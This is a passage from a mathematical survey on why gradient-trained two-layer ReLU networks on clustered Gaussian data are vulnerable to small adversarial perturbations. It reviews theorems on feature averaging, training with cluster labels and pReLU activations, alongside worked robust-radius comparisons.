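and $D$ is at least $0.85d$. The move therefore raises the input of no positive neuron, but some negative neurons may again start far below zero.

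The earlier proof limited how far below zero an input can be by using the fact that a training point contributes nothing to a neuron that is inactive on it. A new example contributes to no neuron, so Frei and colleagues use the training examples from its cluster instead. Suppose that a negative neuron had an input below $-(\kappa+2\Delta+1)S_j$ at $x$. Replacing $x$ by a training example from the same cluster changes only the noise, which raises the input by at most $2\Delta S_j$. The neuron would then be inactive on all training examples in the cluster, so none of them would contribute to it. The other clusters' inner products with $x$ are too small to push the input so low. A first move of $\eta_1=(\kappa+2\Delta+1)/D$ times $u$ therefore brings every negative neuron to an input of at least zero.

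From there on, each further step reduces the output. A step of $\eta$ times $u$ lowers it by at least $\eta D\sum_qA_q^-$. At least $ck$ clusters are negative, and each has a total of at least $7/(8(3d+\Delta+1))$, so the decrease is at least about $\eta ck/4$. The vector $u$ has a length of at most $\sqrt{1.1\,kd}$. Per unit of distance, the output therefore falls by at least

$$0.23\,\sqrt{\frac{c^2k}{d}}.$$

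Frei and colleagues keep moving the example until the output has fallen by 3, from at most 2 (they round up the bound of 1.5) to at most $-1$. Dividing 3 by the rate of decrease gives a distance of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$. The first move has length at most of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, so the total has the order stated in the theorem. For a new example from a negative cluster, the move is along $+u$ and the two kinds of neurons swap roles.

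### Comparison with a linear classifier and with nearest neighbours

The linear classifier $\frac1d\,u\cdot x$ also has a slope of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, and its output on a new example has size about 1. A trained ReLU network need not have a flat boundary, but when the classes are of comparable size, its output changes along $u$ at least as fast as the linear classifier's, up to a constant. The explicit robust network with one neuron per cluster, by contrast, has a slope of $4/\sqrt d$ near $x$ for any number of clusters. *Feature Averaging* analyses the same robust network up to scale and proves that its robust radius is at least $\sqrt d/3$ for nearly all new examples.

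Frei and colleagues compare a very wide network that fits every training example with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. They use tight clusters with $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, so examples from the same cluster are at a distance of order 1 and examples from different clusters are at a distance of order $\sqrt d$. Both methods classify nearly every new example correctly, but changing the nearest-neighbour label requires a perturbation that moves the input about halfway to another cluster.

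The nearest-neighbour rule stays robust with much more noise. At $\sigma=1$ and with nearly orthogonal means, the squared distance from a new example to a training example is about $2d$ within its cluster and $4d$ outside it. The plane halfway between a training example in its cluster and one outside it is then about $\sqrt d/2$ from the new example, so the nearest-neighbour radius is still of order $\sqrt d$.

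Exact numbers are available when the noise vanishes, the means are orthogonal and the classes have the same size. In this table, $d=10{,}000$ and the trained network is the symmetric KKT point from the earlier example with orthogonal inputs.

| Classifier | Robust radius, $k=26$ | Robust radius, $k=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| One neuron per cluster | at least 50 | at least 50 |
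| Linear classifier along $u$ | 19.6 | 3.2 |
| Trained ReLU network | 19.6 | 3.2 |

The constants in the proof are far too loose to show this gap. For $k=1{,}000$ they give a perturbation of length 65, which is about 20 times the true radius and more than the 50 that the robust network is guaranteed to withstand. For $k=26$ they give a perturbation longer than the distance between two clusters. The theorem therefore describes how the radius scales as $d$ and $k$ grow, but gives little information about its size for particular values.

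### Vanishing noise and few clusters

As $\sigma$ tends to 0, the clusters shrink to $k$ points. A training set of $k\ln^2(d)$ examples then contains all of them with high probability, so every new example repeats a training example. Robustness on new data becomes the same as robustness on training data, and the result is the theorem of Vardi and colleagues with $k$ points in place of $n$. Since $\Delta$ vanishes too, the assumption becomes

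$$k\le\frac{d+1}{10(\kappa+1)}.$$

This condition has a constant of 10, where the 2022 theorem has 3. Frei and colleagues call their theorem a strict generalization of the earlier one, which is correct only up to this constant. For orthogonal points in 9,999 dimensions, the older theorem allows 3,333 points and the newer one 1,000. However, the newer theorem also allows repeated examples. Two copies of the same input have inner product $d$, which violates the 2022 condition, but the newer theorem uses cluster totals, in which their coefficients are added together.

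Fragility requires a growing number of clusters. If $k$ stays bounded as $d$ grows, the bound on $\|z\|$ is of order $\sqrt d$, which is too large to show fragility. The earlier example with two orthogonal points shows that this is not just a weakness of the proof. The classes must also not be too unequal, because in general the theorem proves non-robustness only when $c^2k$ grows without bound.

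### Does a larger network help?

Another theory is that networks are fragile because they are too small. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that fitting data smoothly takes about $d$ times as many parameters as just fitting them. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which the output can change with the input. For a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ examples with noisy labels and inputs of norm about 1, this constant is at least of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, up to logarithmic factors, so keeping it bounded takes about $nd$ parameters.

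The proof counts the functions that a model can represent. It assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian vectors and uniform points on a sphere, for example. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that, under isoperimetry, a function with a moderate Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its average on most inputs. The probability of a deviation of fixed size is roughly $e^{-d/L^2}$, so the probability that one fixed function fits the noise in $n$ labels is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to be likely to fit the noise.

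*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) extends the law to any distribution on a bounded region, with a weaker lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. It also proves that when $n$ grows faster than exponentially in $d$, no model of any size can fit the data with a bounded Lipschitz constant. The original results concern the squared loss. According to a short survey in *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended them to common classification losses.

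All of these results are about which functions a model can represent. If a model is too small, no smooth fit exists, however it is trained. The theorem on clusters covers a case where a robust network does exist, and shows that gradient flow does not find it at any width, so having enough parameters does not solve the problem. In the example with 26 clusters and a million training examples, the law's parameter count, $nd$, is $10^{10}$. A two-layer network reaches that count with a million hidden neurons, but the bound on $\|z\|$ is the same as for a narrow network.

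A robust network needs fewer parameters than that on these data. The robust network with a neuron for each cluster has 260,052 parameters and classifies nearly all of the million examples correctly. This does not contradict Bubeck and Sellke, because their lower bound relies on noise in the labels, and here the cluster determines the label.

### More clusters than a linear classifier can separate

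The assumption allows so few clusters that a linear classifier can separate the two classes. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the trained networks remain accurate and non-robust with many more clusters, including when no linear classifier can separate the classes. As of late 2026, there appears to be no proof or counterexample.

The later theorems on robustness do not cover this case. *Feature Averaging* and *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) both study clusters with small or zero correlation, which are again linearly separable. Other papers drop linear separability but study only accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (2023) shows that these networks can achieve near-optimal test error on data where the label depends on a combination of two features, so no linear classifier succeeds. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking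 in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (2023) studies a similar problem with clusters. A standard XOR problem has four clusters, too few for a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ to count as small.

The best evidence for the fragility half of the conjecture is Vardi and colleagues' experiments with random points and random labels, where each training point acts as a cluster without noise. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear classifier can almost never separate randomly labeled points once there are clearly more than $2d$ of them. The largest datasets were far beyond that limit, and a single small perturbation still flipped the network's predictions on nearly all the training points. Because the clusters have no noise, the experiments cannot test accuracy on new examples.

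The theorem also leaves out a wide range of cluster numbers for which the data are still separable. For random means, it covers only up to about $\sqrt d$ clusters, because it relies on the same worst-case estimate as the 2022 proof. If the labels are random too, the sign of $u\cdot x$ remains correct for nearly all new examples until the number of clusters $k$ comes close to $d$, up to logarithmic factors. A proof for this range would be a natural first step toward the conjecture.

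## Do hidden neurons learn averages of clusters during training?

Every KKT point for clustered data is fragile, but that result does not describe a trained network's neurons or show how early in training the fragility appears. *Feature Averaging*, by Binghui Li, Zhixuan Pan, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, answers both questions in a narrower setting by following gradient descent step by step. After a finite number of steps, every hidden neuron's weight vector is almost exactly a positive multiple of the average of its own class's cluster means.

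### The theorem

The data come from the same kind of clusters as before, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate and with means that are exactly orthogonal. The smaller class must keep at least a constant share of the clusters. The network has $h$ hidden neurons, half of them with output weight $2/h$ and half with $-2/h$. These output weights stay fixed. Gradient descent with step size $\tau$ trains only the hidden weights and biases, on the logistic loss, and these parameters start as independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\omega$. Up to constant factors, the theorem requires

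- $d\ge k^{10}$ and $n\ge k^7$, with $n$ at most $e^{O(\log^2 d)}$;
- a width $h$ proportional to $k$;
- $\tau\le d^{-2}$ and $\omega^2\le\tau k^{-5}$.

*Let $T$ be any number of steps between order $1/\tau$ and $e^{\tilde O(\sqrt k)}$, where $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. With probability tending to 1 over the training set and the starting weights, the network after $T$ steps has three properties:*

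- *It classifies a new example correctly with probability at least $1-e^{-\Omega(\log^2 d)}$.*
- *There is a number $\beta$, at least of constant size, such that every positive neuron satisfies*

$$\Big\|w_j-\frac{\beta}{d}\sum_{q:\,y^{(q)}=1}\mu_q\Big\|=o\big(1/\sqrt d\big),$$

*every negative neuron satisfies the same with the negative clusters, and all biases are $o(1)$.*
- *With probability at least $1-e^{-\Omega(\log^2 d)}$, some perturbation of size of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips the label of a new example.*

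Each cluster mean contributes a term of length $\beta/\sqrt d$ to the sum. The error is small even compared with one such term, so every neuron includes all the clusters of its class with roughly equal weights. For fixed output weights, this also proves a conjecture from *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that was stated for networks with both layers trained.

### Neurons turn before they grow

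The explanation starts from an effect that Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, described for very small starting weights. While all the weights are small, the output is close to zero, so every example counts equally in the gradient and the neurons do not influence one another. In this phase each neuron turns much faster than it grows. A neuron with a positive output weight turns to increase $\sum_i y_i\max(0,w\cdot x_i)$ among vectors $w$ of length 1, and a neuron with a negative output weight turns to decrease it. The sum has finitely many strict local maxima and minima, so even a very wide network ends up with few distinct directions before its loss has fallen much. This argument takes the limit as the starting weights go to zero. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*,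 proved the effect for small but nonzero starting weights. They assume that any two inputs have a cosine of at least $\nu>0$ if their labels agree and at most $-\nu$ if they differ, and they show that alignment then takes time at most of order $(\log n)/\sqrt\nu$. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, treated general data and found that alignment can remove directions the network still needs. On one simple dataset, training then never fits the data, however wide the network is.

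When clusters are orthogonal, the cosine between examples from different clusters is near zero and can be positive or negative, so the theorem of Min and colleagues does not apply. Li and colleagues therefore analyse the steps of gradient descent directly.

### Why all clusters of a class get the same weight

One step changes the weight vector of neuron $j$ as follows:

$$w_j\leftarrow w_j+\frac{\tau v_j}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,w_j\cdot x_i+b_j\ge0}y_i\,g_i\,x_i,\qquad g_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y_iN_\theta(x_i)}}.$$

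The factor $g_i$ scales example $i$'s contribution to the gradient. It starts at about $\frac12$ for every example and shrinks as the example's margin grows.

Only examples that activate a neuron contribute to its gradient. Because of the noise, each neuron is typically activated by examples from every cluster at the start, so it learns from all the clusters rather than specialising in some of them. A random weight vector may have a negative inner product with a cluster's mean, but the noise in an example is about as long as the mean and often outweighs it. For a randomly chosen neuron and cluster, the share of the cluster's examples that activate the neuron is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. There are $hk$ pairs of neuron and cluster, so the smallest share is typically of order $1/(hk)$, which still amounts to many examples when $n$ is a high power of $k$.

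These few examples are enough for the first step. For a positive neuron and a positive cluster, each active example in the cluster has an inner product of about $d$ with every other example in the cluster, while examples from other clusters interfere by at most $4\sqrt d\ln d$ each. If $d$ is a high enough power of $k$, the cluster's own examples outweigh this interference, so after one step the neuron is active on every training example of its class.

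For this to happen, the first step must be larger than the starting weights, but the stated condition on $\omega$ is too loose to guarantee this. The proof uses starting inputs of at most $2\tau\sqrt d/(nh)$, which requires an $\omega$ of order $\tau/(nh\sqrt d)$, far below the stated upper limit of $\sqrt\tau k^{-5/2}$. The argument still works for these smaller weights, which the condition permits.

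From the second step on, the positive examples update all positive neurons identically, so the differences between these neurons stay fixed while the part they share keeps growing. The negative examples push a positive neuron away until they no longer activate it and then stop affecting it, so their coefficients remain tiny.

It remains to compare the clusters within one neuron. Let $\beta_q$ be the input that the neurons of a class receive from the mean of their cluster $q$, which is also roughly the margin of the examples in that cluster. If the cluster has $n_q$ examples, each step raises $\beta_q$ by about

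$$\frac{2\tau d}{h}\cdot\frac{n_q}{n}\cdot\frac1{1+e^{\beta_q}}.$$

A larger cluster contributes more to the gradient at first, but its margins then grow faster, which shrinks its contribution. For small steps, the solution satisfies $\beta_q+e^{\beta_q}=1+a_qt$ after $t$ steps, with $a_q=2\tau d\,n_q/(hn)$, so $\beta_q$ eventually grows like the logarithm of $t$.

The synthetic experiment in *Feature Averaging* has $k=10$, $d=3{,}072$, $n=1{,}000$, $h=10$ and $\tau=0.001$. Suppose one cluster has 110 of the examples and another has 90. Their coefficients at first grow in the ratio 1.22. After 100 steps they are about 1.79 and 1.60, a ratio of 1.12, and after 160,000 steps they would be about 9.3 and 9.1, a ratio of 1.02. The difference settles at $\ln(110/90)\approx0.2$, so the ratio approaches 1 as both coefficients grow. Under the theorem's assumptions, each cluster has at least about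 $k^6$ examples, so the cluster sizes are nearly equal from the start. Li and colleagues prove by induction over the steps that the margins of any two training examples stay within $o(k^{-2.5})$ of each other.

The same equations explain why the negative biases are missing. Each example changes a neuron's bias by the example's coefficient, but it changes the neuron's input on that example's cluster by about $d$ times as much. With five positive clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the positive examples raise the bias of a positive neuron to only about $0.0016\,\beta$. The robust network with one neuron per cluster would need a bias of $-\beta/2$ at this scale.

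### The cost in robustness

The trained network is close to

$$\beta\,\max\Big(0,\frac1d\sum_{y^{(q)}=1}\mu_q\cdot x\Big)-\beta\,\max\Big(0,\frac1d\sum_{y^{(q)}=-1}\mu_q\cdot x\Big).$$

This is the earlier averaging network, with cluster means in place of the training inputs. Suppose the classes are of equal size and the input is the mean of a positive cluster. Subtracting $\mu_q/k$ for every positive cluster and adding it for every negative one then lowers the output from $\beta$ to 0. This perturbation has length $\sqrt{d/k}$. The proof uses one four times as long to allow for noise and errors, which lowers the output to about $-2\beta$.

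The best possible radius for orthogonal means is $\sqrt{d/2}$, so the averaging network's radius is smaller than the best possible by a factor of $\sqrt{k/2}$. In the synthetic experiment, the averaging network has a radius of about 17.5, while the best possible radius is 39.2.

### Comparison with the endpoint theorem

| | Endpoint theorem for clusters | Feature-averaging theorem |
|---|---|---|
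| Training | Gradient flow, infinite time | Gradient descent, finite number of steps |
| Trained layers | Both | Hidden layer only |
| Starting weights | Any, provided that training fits the data | Very small |
| Width | Any | Proportional to $k$ |
| Cluster means | Nearly orthogonal; about $\sqrt d$ of them if random | Exactly orthogonal; at most about $d^{1/10}$ of them |
| Training examples | At least $k\ln^2 d$ | At least of order $k^7$ |
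| Conclusion | Every possible limit is fragile | One explicit network, which is fragile |

The newer theorem gives an explicit solution without assuming that training fits the data, but it allows far fewer clusters than the endpoint theorem. Because $k$ can be at most about $d^{1/10}$, the perturbation is never smaller than about $d^{0.45}$, which is not far below $\sqrt d$. The endpoint theorem allows enough clusters to reduce the perturbation to about $d^{1/4}$. A tenfold loss of robustness takes 200 clusters, for which the newer theorem's condition $d\ge k^{10}$ requires about $10^{23}$ dimensions.

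The limits on the number of steps are also restrictive. The lower limit is at least $d^2\ge k^{20}$ and the upper limit is about $e^{\sqrt k}$. With the hidden constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored, the lower limit can be below the upper one only when there are more than about 46,000 clusters. Li and colleagues write that they chose the powers of $k$ for ease of calculation and that tighter ones may be possible. Their experiments with ten clusters suggest that averaging can occur at much smaller sizes.

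The two descriptions of the trained network agree where one can compare them directly. For orthogonal means without noise and classes of equal size, the symmetric KKT point from the earlier example gives the clusters of the opposite class a relative weight of $-k/(2d+k)$, which is $-0.0016$ for $k=10$ and $d=3{,}072$. An averaging network gives the opposite class's clusters almost no weight, so it points nearly in the direction of a KKT point.

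### Training on the cluster labels

If the trouble is that all clusters of a class pull on a neuron in the same way, then labels that distinguish the clusters should help. *Feature Averaging* contains a proof of this. The network now has $k$ outputs $f_1,\dots,f_k$, one for each cluster. Each output is the average of a fixed number of ReLU neurons of its own, without biases. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities,

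$$p_q(x)=\frac{e^{f_q(x)}}{\sum_l e^{f_l(x)}},$$

and gradient descent minimizes the average of $-\log p_q(x_i)$, where $q$ is the cluster that example $i$ came from. The binary prediction is positive if the probabilities of the positive clusters add up to more than those of the negative clusters.

*Under the same assumptions on the data, step size and starting weights, let $T$ lie between order $k^8/\tau$ and $e^{\tilde O(\sqrt k)}$. With probability tending to 1, the network after $T$ steps has three properties:*

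- *Its binary prediction is correct on a new example with probability at least $1-e^{-\Omega(\log^2 d)}$.*
- *There is a number $\beta$, at least of order $\log k$, such that every neuron belonging to output $q$ satisfies $\|w-\beta\mu_q/d\|=o(1/\sqrt d)$.*
- *With probability at least $1-e^{-\Omega(\log^2 d)}$ over a new example, no perturbation up to a size of order $\sqrt d$ changes the binary prediction.*

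The proof gives a radius of $\sqrt d/10$. The neurons separate because the new loss distinguishes between clusters of the same class. An example from cluster $q$ attracts the neurons of output $q$ with strength $1-p_q$, and every other example that activates them repels them with strength $p_q$, even if it belongs to the same class. At the start of training, these strengths are about $1-1/k$ and $1/k$.

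Robustness then follows from the lengths of the weight vectors, which are about $\beta/\sqrt d$. A perturbation of size $\sqrt d/10$ changes each output by at most about $\beta/10$, so the output of the correct cluster stays above roughly $0.9\beta$ and all the others stay below roughly $0.1\beta$. Almost $k$ outputs may belong to the opposite class, but the sum of their exponentials is still smaller than the exponential of the correct output if $0.8\beta$ exceeds $\ln k$. So $\beta$ has to reach order $\log k$, which is why the theorem requires more steps than before. The softmax replaces the negative biases of the explicit robust network, because it makes small contributions from many wrong clusters negligible.

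A network can fit the finer labels without being robust. Li and colleagues give a counterexample in which the neuron for cluster $q$ has the weight vector $\mu_q+\sum_l\mu_l$, where the sum runs over all clusters of the same class, including $q$ itself. On an example from cluster $q$, the correct output is about $2d$, the outputs for the rest of the class are about $d$, and those for the other class are near 0. The network classifies the cluster correctly almost every time and its loss is exponentially small in $d$, but a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ still flips its binary prediction. With $k$ labels, the implicit bias of gradient descent leads to a robust network even though a fragile one like this also has low loss, whereas with two labels it leads to a fragile network even though a robust one exists.

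### Experiments

The synthetic experiment had five positive and five negative clusters, starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.00001, and 100 training steps. This setup is far outside the theorem's conditions, since $k^{10}$ is ten billion and $d^{-2}$ is about $10^{-7}$. Li and colleagues measured the cosine between each neuron's weight vector and each cluster mean. After training on two labels, every neuron had nearly the same cosine with all five means of its own class and a smaller cosine with the other five means. An exact average of five orthogonal means has a cosine of $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$ with each. After training on ten labels, each group of neurons had a large cosine only with its own cluster.

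They then varied one condition at a time. Averaging persisted with 10,000 and 50,000 examples, with means half or twice as long relative to the noise, and with means whose norms ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 times the standard value. It also persisted when the means had small positive cosines with one another, but they tried cosines only up to 0.009. They conclude that the step size and starting weights both have to be small, based on runs with step sizes up to 0.01 and starting weights up to 0.001. The mechanism makes this plausible for the starting weights. With starting weights of 0.00001, a neuron's first inputs are about 0.0008, and a typical first step adds about 0.015 to its inputs on examples from its own class. With starting weights of 0.001, the first inputs are about 0.08, so one step can no longer activate every neuron on its whole class.

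In a network with 100 neurons, adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs, also pushed them toward separate clusters. It worked best with attacks of size 40, close to half the distance between two cluster means. The neurons separated less completely than with ten labels, and the network was slightly less robust.

To test this on real images, Li and colleagues turned CIFAR-10 into a two-class problem by merging its first five classes and its last five. They took a ResNet18, a standard deep image network, that had already been trained on the ten classes, replaced its last layer with a two-layer ReLU network with 30 hidden neurons, and trained only this network. The average internal representation of each original class served as a cluster mean. With two labels, the neurons again learned averages, and with ten labels, the cosines between neurons and class means formed an almost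 diagonal pattern. They found the same with image representations from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. In both cases the classes already formed clusters before the two-layer network saw them. The experiments therefore test whether a shallow classifier averages existing features, but not how a deep network trained from scratch on two labels would represent the images.

A further test trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, with the merged classes, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with odd and even as the two classes. Networks trained on ten labels were more accurate under attack than those trained on two, both for Euclidean perturbations and for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The paper plots these results but does not list the accuracies. The test supports the practical advice but does not show that averaging was the reason, because finer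 labels could change a deep network in many other ways.

These robustness tests also don't match the theorem. To get a binary prediction from the ten outputs, Li and colleagues added the raw outputs of the positive classes and subtracted those of the negative ones, without the softmax. If the neurons have no bias and point exactly along single means, the result is the earlier bias-free network with one neuron per cluster, whose radius at a cluster mean is $\sqrt{d/(1+k/2)}$. On the synthetic data that radius is 22.6, compared with 17.5 for averaging. With the softmax, it would approach 39.2 as $\beta$ grows, so the synthetic test may understate how much the finer labels help.

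### Follow-up work on the training path

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, studied a setting without the noise that exposes every neuron to every cluster. The training points are exactly orthogonal, and gradient flow trains both layers of a network without biases on the squared loss. A point that does not activate a neuron at the start never will, so each neuron can learn only from the half or so of its class that activates it. They prove that, in the limit where the starting weights go to zero, the loss stays flat for long periods between sudden drops. At each drop, one neuron grows from almost nothing and fits all the remaining points of its class that activate it. Each new neuron covers about half of what is left, so a width of order $\log n$ is enough to fit all $n$ points. In their illustration, six neurons fit 64 points,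 and the drops came at the times the theory predicted.

Each of these neurons averages over part of a class, and the parts differ from neuron to neuron. Town and colleagues do not study robustness, but their description of the limit for labels $\pm1$ is enough to compute a perturbation. Suppose the inputs have norm $\sqrt d$ and $n_-$ of them are negative. In the limit, the weight vector of each negative neuron is a combination of negative examples with nonnegative coefficients. Adding $t$ times every negative example to a positive input therefore activates all the negative neurons, and their combined output is $t$ times the sum of their outputs on the negative examples, or $-tn_-$. The positive neurons' outputs do not change. The network's output falls from 1 to 0 at $t=1/n_-$, which corresponds to a perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/n_-}$. The network is therefore about as fragile as one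 whose neurons average over whole classes.

Neurons also tend toward few directions when training is noisy. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) studies very wide two-layer networks trained for regression by stochastic gradient descent with added noise. Their neurons end up along finitely many directions, and the bound on the number of directions depends only on how many ways a linear classifier can divide the training inputs in two. For deeper networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. Boursier and Flammarion cite several observations of early alignment in more complex architectures and on real data. But according to the survey chapter *Compressive Sensing* (2026), extending the theory to ReLU networks with more than two layers seems to be "widely open".

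## Can a different activation make gradient flow find a robust network?

Training on cluster labels leads gradient descent to a robust network, but someone has to know the clusters to label the data. Hancheng Min and René Vidal looked for a remedy that keeps the two original labels. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, they replaced the ReLU with a related activation they call pReLU and conjectured that its neurons learn single clusters instead of averages. A year later, they proved this for carefully chosen starting weights in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025). GMM stands for Gaussian mixture model, the kind of clustered data studied here.

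Both papers scale the inputs to a norm of about 1. The cluster means $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt d$ in each coordinate, so the noise vector has a length of about $\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the same number as in the theorem of Frei and colleagues. Multiplying a radius by $\sqrt d$ makes it comparable with those in earlier sections. There are $k_+$ positive and $k_-$ negative clusters, and the networks have no biases.

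### The pReLU network

The network computes

$$N_\theta(x)=\sum_{j=1}^h v_j\,\frac{\max(0,w_j\cdot x)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}},\qquad p\ge1,$$

and $p=1$ gives the ordinary ReLU network.

Dividing by the norm gives the network the same homogeneity as a ReLU network. Multiplying $w_j$ by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the numerator by $\alpha^p$ and the denominator by $\alpha^{p-1}$, so the neuron's activation grows by the factor $\alpha$, as it does for a ReLU. Scaling all the weights by $\alpha$ therefore multiplies the output by $\alpha^2$, whereas the factor would be $\alpha^{p+1}$ without the division. The division also keeps $\|w_j\|^2-v_j^2$ constant under gradient flow, so if $\|w_j\|$ and $|v_j|$ are equal at initialization, they stay equal.

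For an input of norm 1, the activation equals

$$\max(0,w_j\cdot x)\,\cos^{p-1}(w_j,x),$$

which is the ReLU's output times a penalty for the angle between the neuron and the input. A neuron that points at one cluster mean has cosine 1 with it and pays no penalty there. A neuron along the average of 50 means has cosine $1/\sqrt{50}\approx0.14$ with each of them, so for $p=3$ its output on each is only 2% of what a ReLU would give.

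### Robust radii of averaging and per-cluster neurons

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* compares two explicit classifiers. The averaging classifier has one ReLU neuron per class:

$$F(x)=\max\Big(0,\sum_{y^{(q)}=1}\mu_q\cdot x\Big)-\max\Big(0,\sum_{y^{(q)}=-1}\mu_q\cdot x\Big).$$

The per-cluster classifier has one pReLU neuron for each cluster:

$$F^{(p)}(x)=\sum_{y^{(q)}=1}\max(0,\mu_q\cdot x)^p-\sum_{y^{(q)}=-1}\max(0,\mu_q\cdot x)^p.$$

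Both are accurate on new examples if the dimension is large enough. Their robust radii are easiest to find at the mean of a positive cluster, where there is no noise.

$F$ is the averaging network from the previous section, and its radius of $\sqrt{d/k}$ becomes $1/\sqrt k$ on the scale used here. The shortest perturbation has to bring $u\cdot x$ from 1 to 0, where $u=\sum_qy^{(q)}\mu_q$, and it lies along $u$, which has length $\sqrt k$. With 100 clusters, the radius is 0.1.

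For $F^{(p)}$, suppose a perturbation lowers the input's component along its own mean by $s$ and raises its components along the negative means by amounts $\delta_q\ge0$. The positive neurons still contribute at least $(1-s)^p$, and the negative ones now contribute $\sum_q\delta_q^p$. To reach the boundary, the perturbation needs

$$\Big(\sum_q\delta_q^p\Big)^{1/p}\ge1-s.$$

If $p\ge2$, the left side is at most $b=\big(\sum_q\delta_q^2\big)^{1/2}$. Hence $s+b\ge1$, and the perturbation has length at least $\sqrt{s^2+b^2}\ge\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$. Moving halfway to any negative mean reaches the boundary and has length $\sqrt2/2$, so the radius is $\sqrt2/2$ for any number of clusters.

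With $p=1$, the condition becomes $\sum_q\delta_q\ge1-s$, and an attacker can meet it with a small perturbation by spreading the change over all the negative means. The best choice is $s=\delta_q=1/(k_-+1)$, which gives a radius of $1/\sqrt{k_-+1}$. Separate neurons alone are therefore not enough for robustness. The ReLU network also needs negative biases, which the robust networks of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues use. In a pReLU network, the power suppresses small activations instead. If an attacker raises the input's components along 50 negative means by 0.02 each, 50 ReLU neurons together subtract 1 from the output, but with $p=3$ they subtract only 0.0004.

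The same minimization works for powers between 1 and 2. With 50 clusters in each class, the radii are as follows.

| Classifier | Robust radius at a cluster mean |
|---|---|
| Averaging classifier $F$ | 0.10 |
| One neuron per cluster, $p=1$ | 0.14 |
| One neuron per cluster, $p=1.5$ | 0.46 |
| One neuron per cluster, $p\ge2$ | 0.71 |

Noise changes these values little if $d/\sigma^2$ is much larger than $k^2\log k$. For some constant $C$, a perturbation of length $(1+\rho)/\sqrt k$ along $u$ flips the prediction of $F$ on a new example with probability at least $1-2e^{-Cd\rho^2/(k\sigma^2)}$. For $p\ge2$, the per-cluster classifier withstands every perturbation up to $(\sqrt2-\delta)/2$ with probability at least

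$$1-2(k+1)\,e^{-Cd\delta^2/(2k^2\sigma^2)}.$$

### What the margin problem favours

In ReLU networks, a single neuron can fit many clusters with small weights by pointing along the average of their means. The power $p$ changes how large those weights must be. To give $m$ clusters a margin of 1, the averaging neuron needs $|v|\,\|w\| = m^{p/2}$, whereas for $m$ separate neurons these products sum to $m$. For $m=50$, the averaging neuron needs 7.1 with $p=1$, 50 with $p=2$ and 354 with $p=3$, while separate neurons need a total of 50 for every $p$.

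If the training examples are the cluster means themselves and $p>2$, then $F^{(p)}$ is the only function that solves the parameter-space margin problem. The squares of a neuron's cosines with the means add up to at most 1, so for $p\ge2$ their $p$-th powers do too. A positive neuron that adds 1 to the objective therefore has outputs that sum to at most 1 over the positive clusters, and the same holds for negative neurons and negative clusters. Giving all $k$ clusters a margin of 1 requires an objective of at least $k$, which $F^{(p)}$ attains. If $p>2$, the powers add up to 1 only for a neuron that points at one of the means, so no other function attains this minimum.

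Gradient flow need not find the optimum, so this does not settle which network training reaches. By symmetry, a pReLU network with one averaging neuron per class still satisfies the KKT conditions on these data and has the same decision boundary as $F$. For ReLU networks, it was enough to show that every KKT point is fragile. A pReLU network has both robust and fragile KKT points, so a proof that training finds a robust one has to follow the weights from their starting values.

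### The conjecture and its current status

Conjecture 1 of *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* concerns gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss, with both layers trained:

*Suppose that the noise and the random starting weights are small enough, and that the training set, the width and the training time are large enough. Then, up to a positive scaling factor, the trained network differs by much less than 1 everywhere on the unit sphere*

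- *from $F$, if $p=1$;*
- *from $F^{(p)}$, if $3\le p<\bar p$, for some $\bar p>3$.*

The upper limit $\bar p$ exists because a high power leaves the neurons with almost no gradient at the start. In 1,000 dimensions, a randomly chosen neuron has a cosine of about 0.03 with a given mean, which makes the penalty factor about $10^{-3}$ for $p=3$ and about $2\times10^{-14}$ for $p=10$.

*Feature Averaging* proved the $p=1$ half for gradient descent with fixed output weights, under the conditions in the previous section. It remains unproved when both layers are trained, although the theorem of Frei and colleagues shows that every possible limit is fragile.

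Min and Vidal write that their 2025 theorem fully proves the conjecture for $p>2$, including powers between 2 and 3. But the theorem uses the squared loss and excludes random starting weights. The conjecture concerns classification losses with random starting weights, and that case is still open.

### How robust can any classifier be?

Min and Vidal first determine the largest attack radius that any classifier can withstand on these data. They prove that for every classifier, attacks of size $\sqrt2/2$ succeed with probability at least $c$, the smaller class's share of the clusters.

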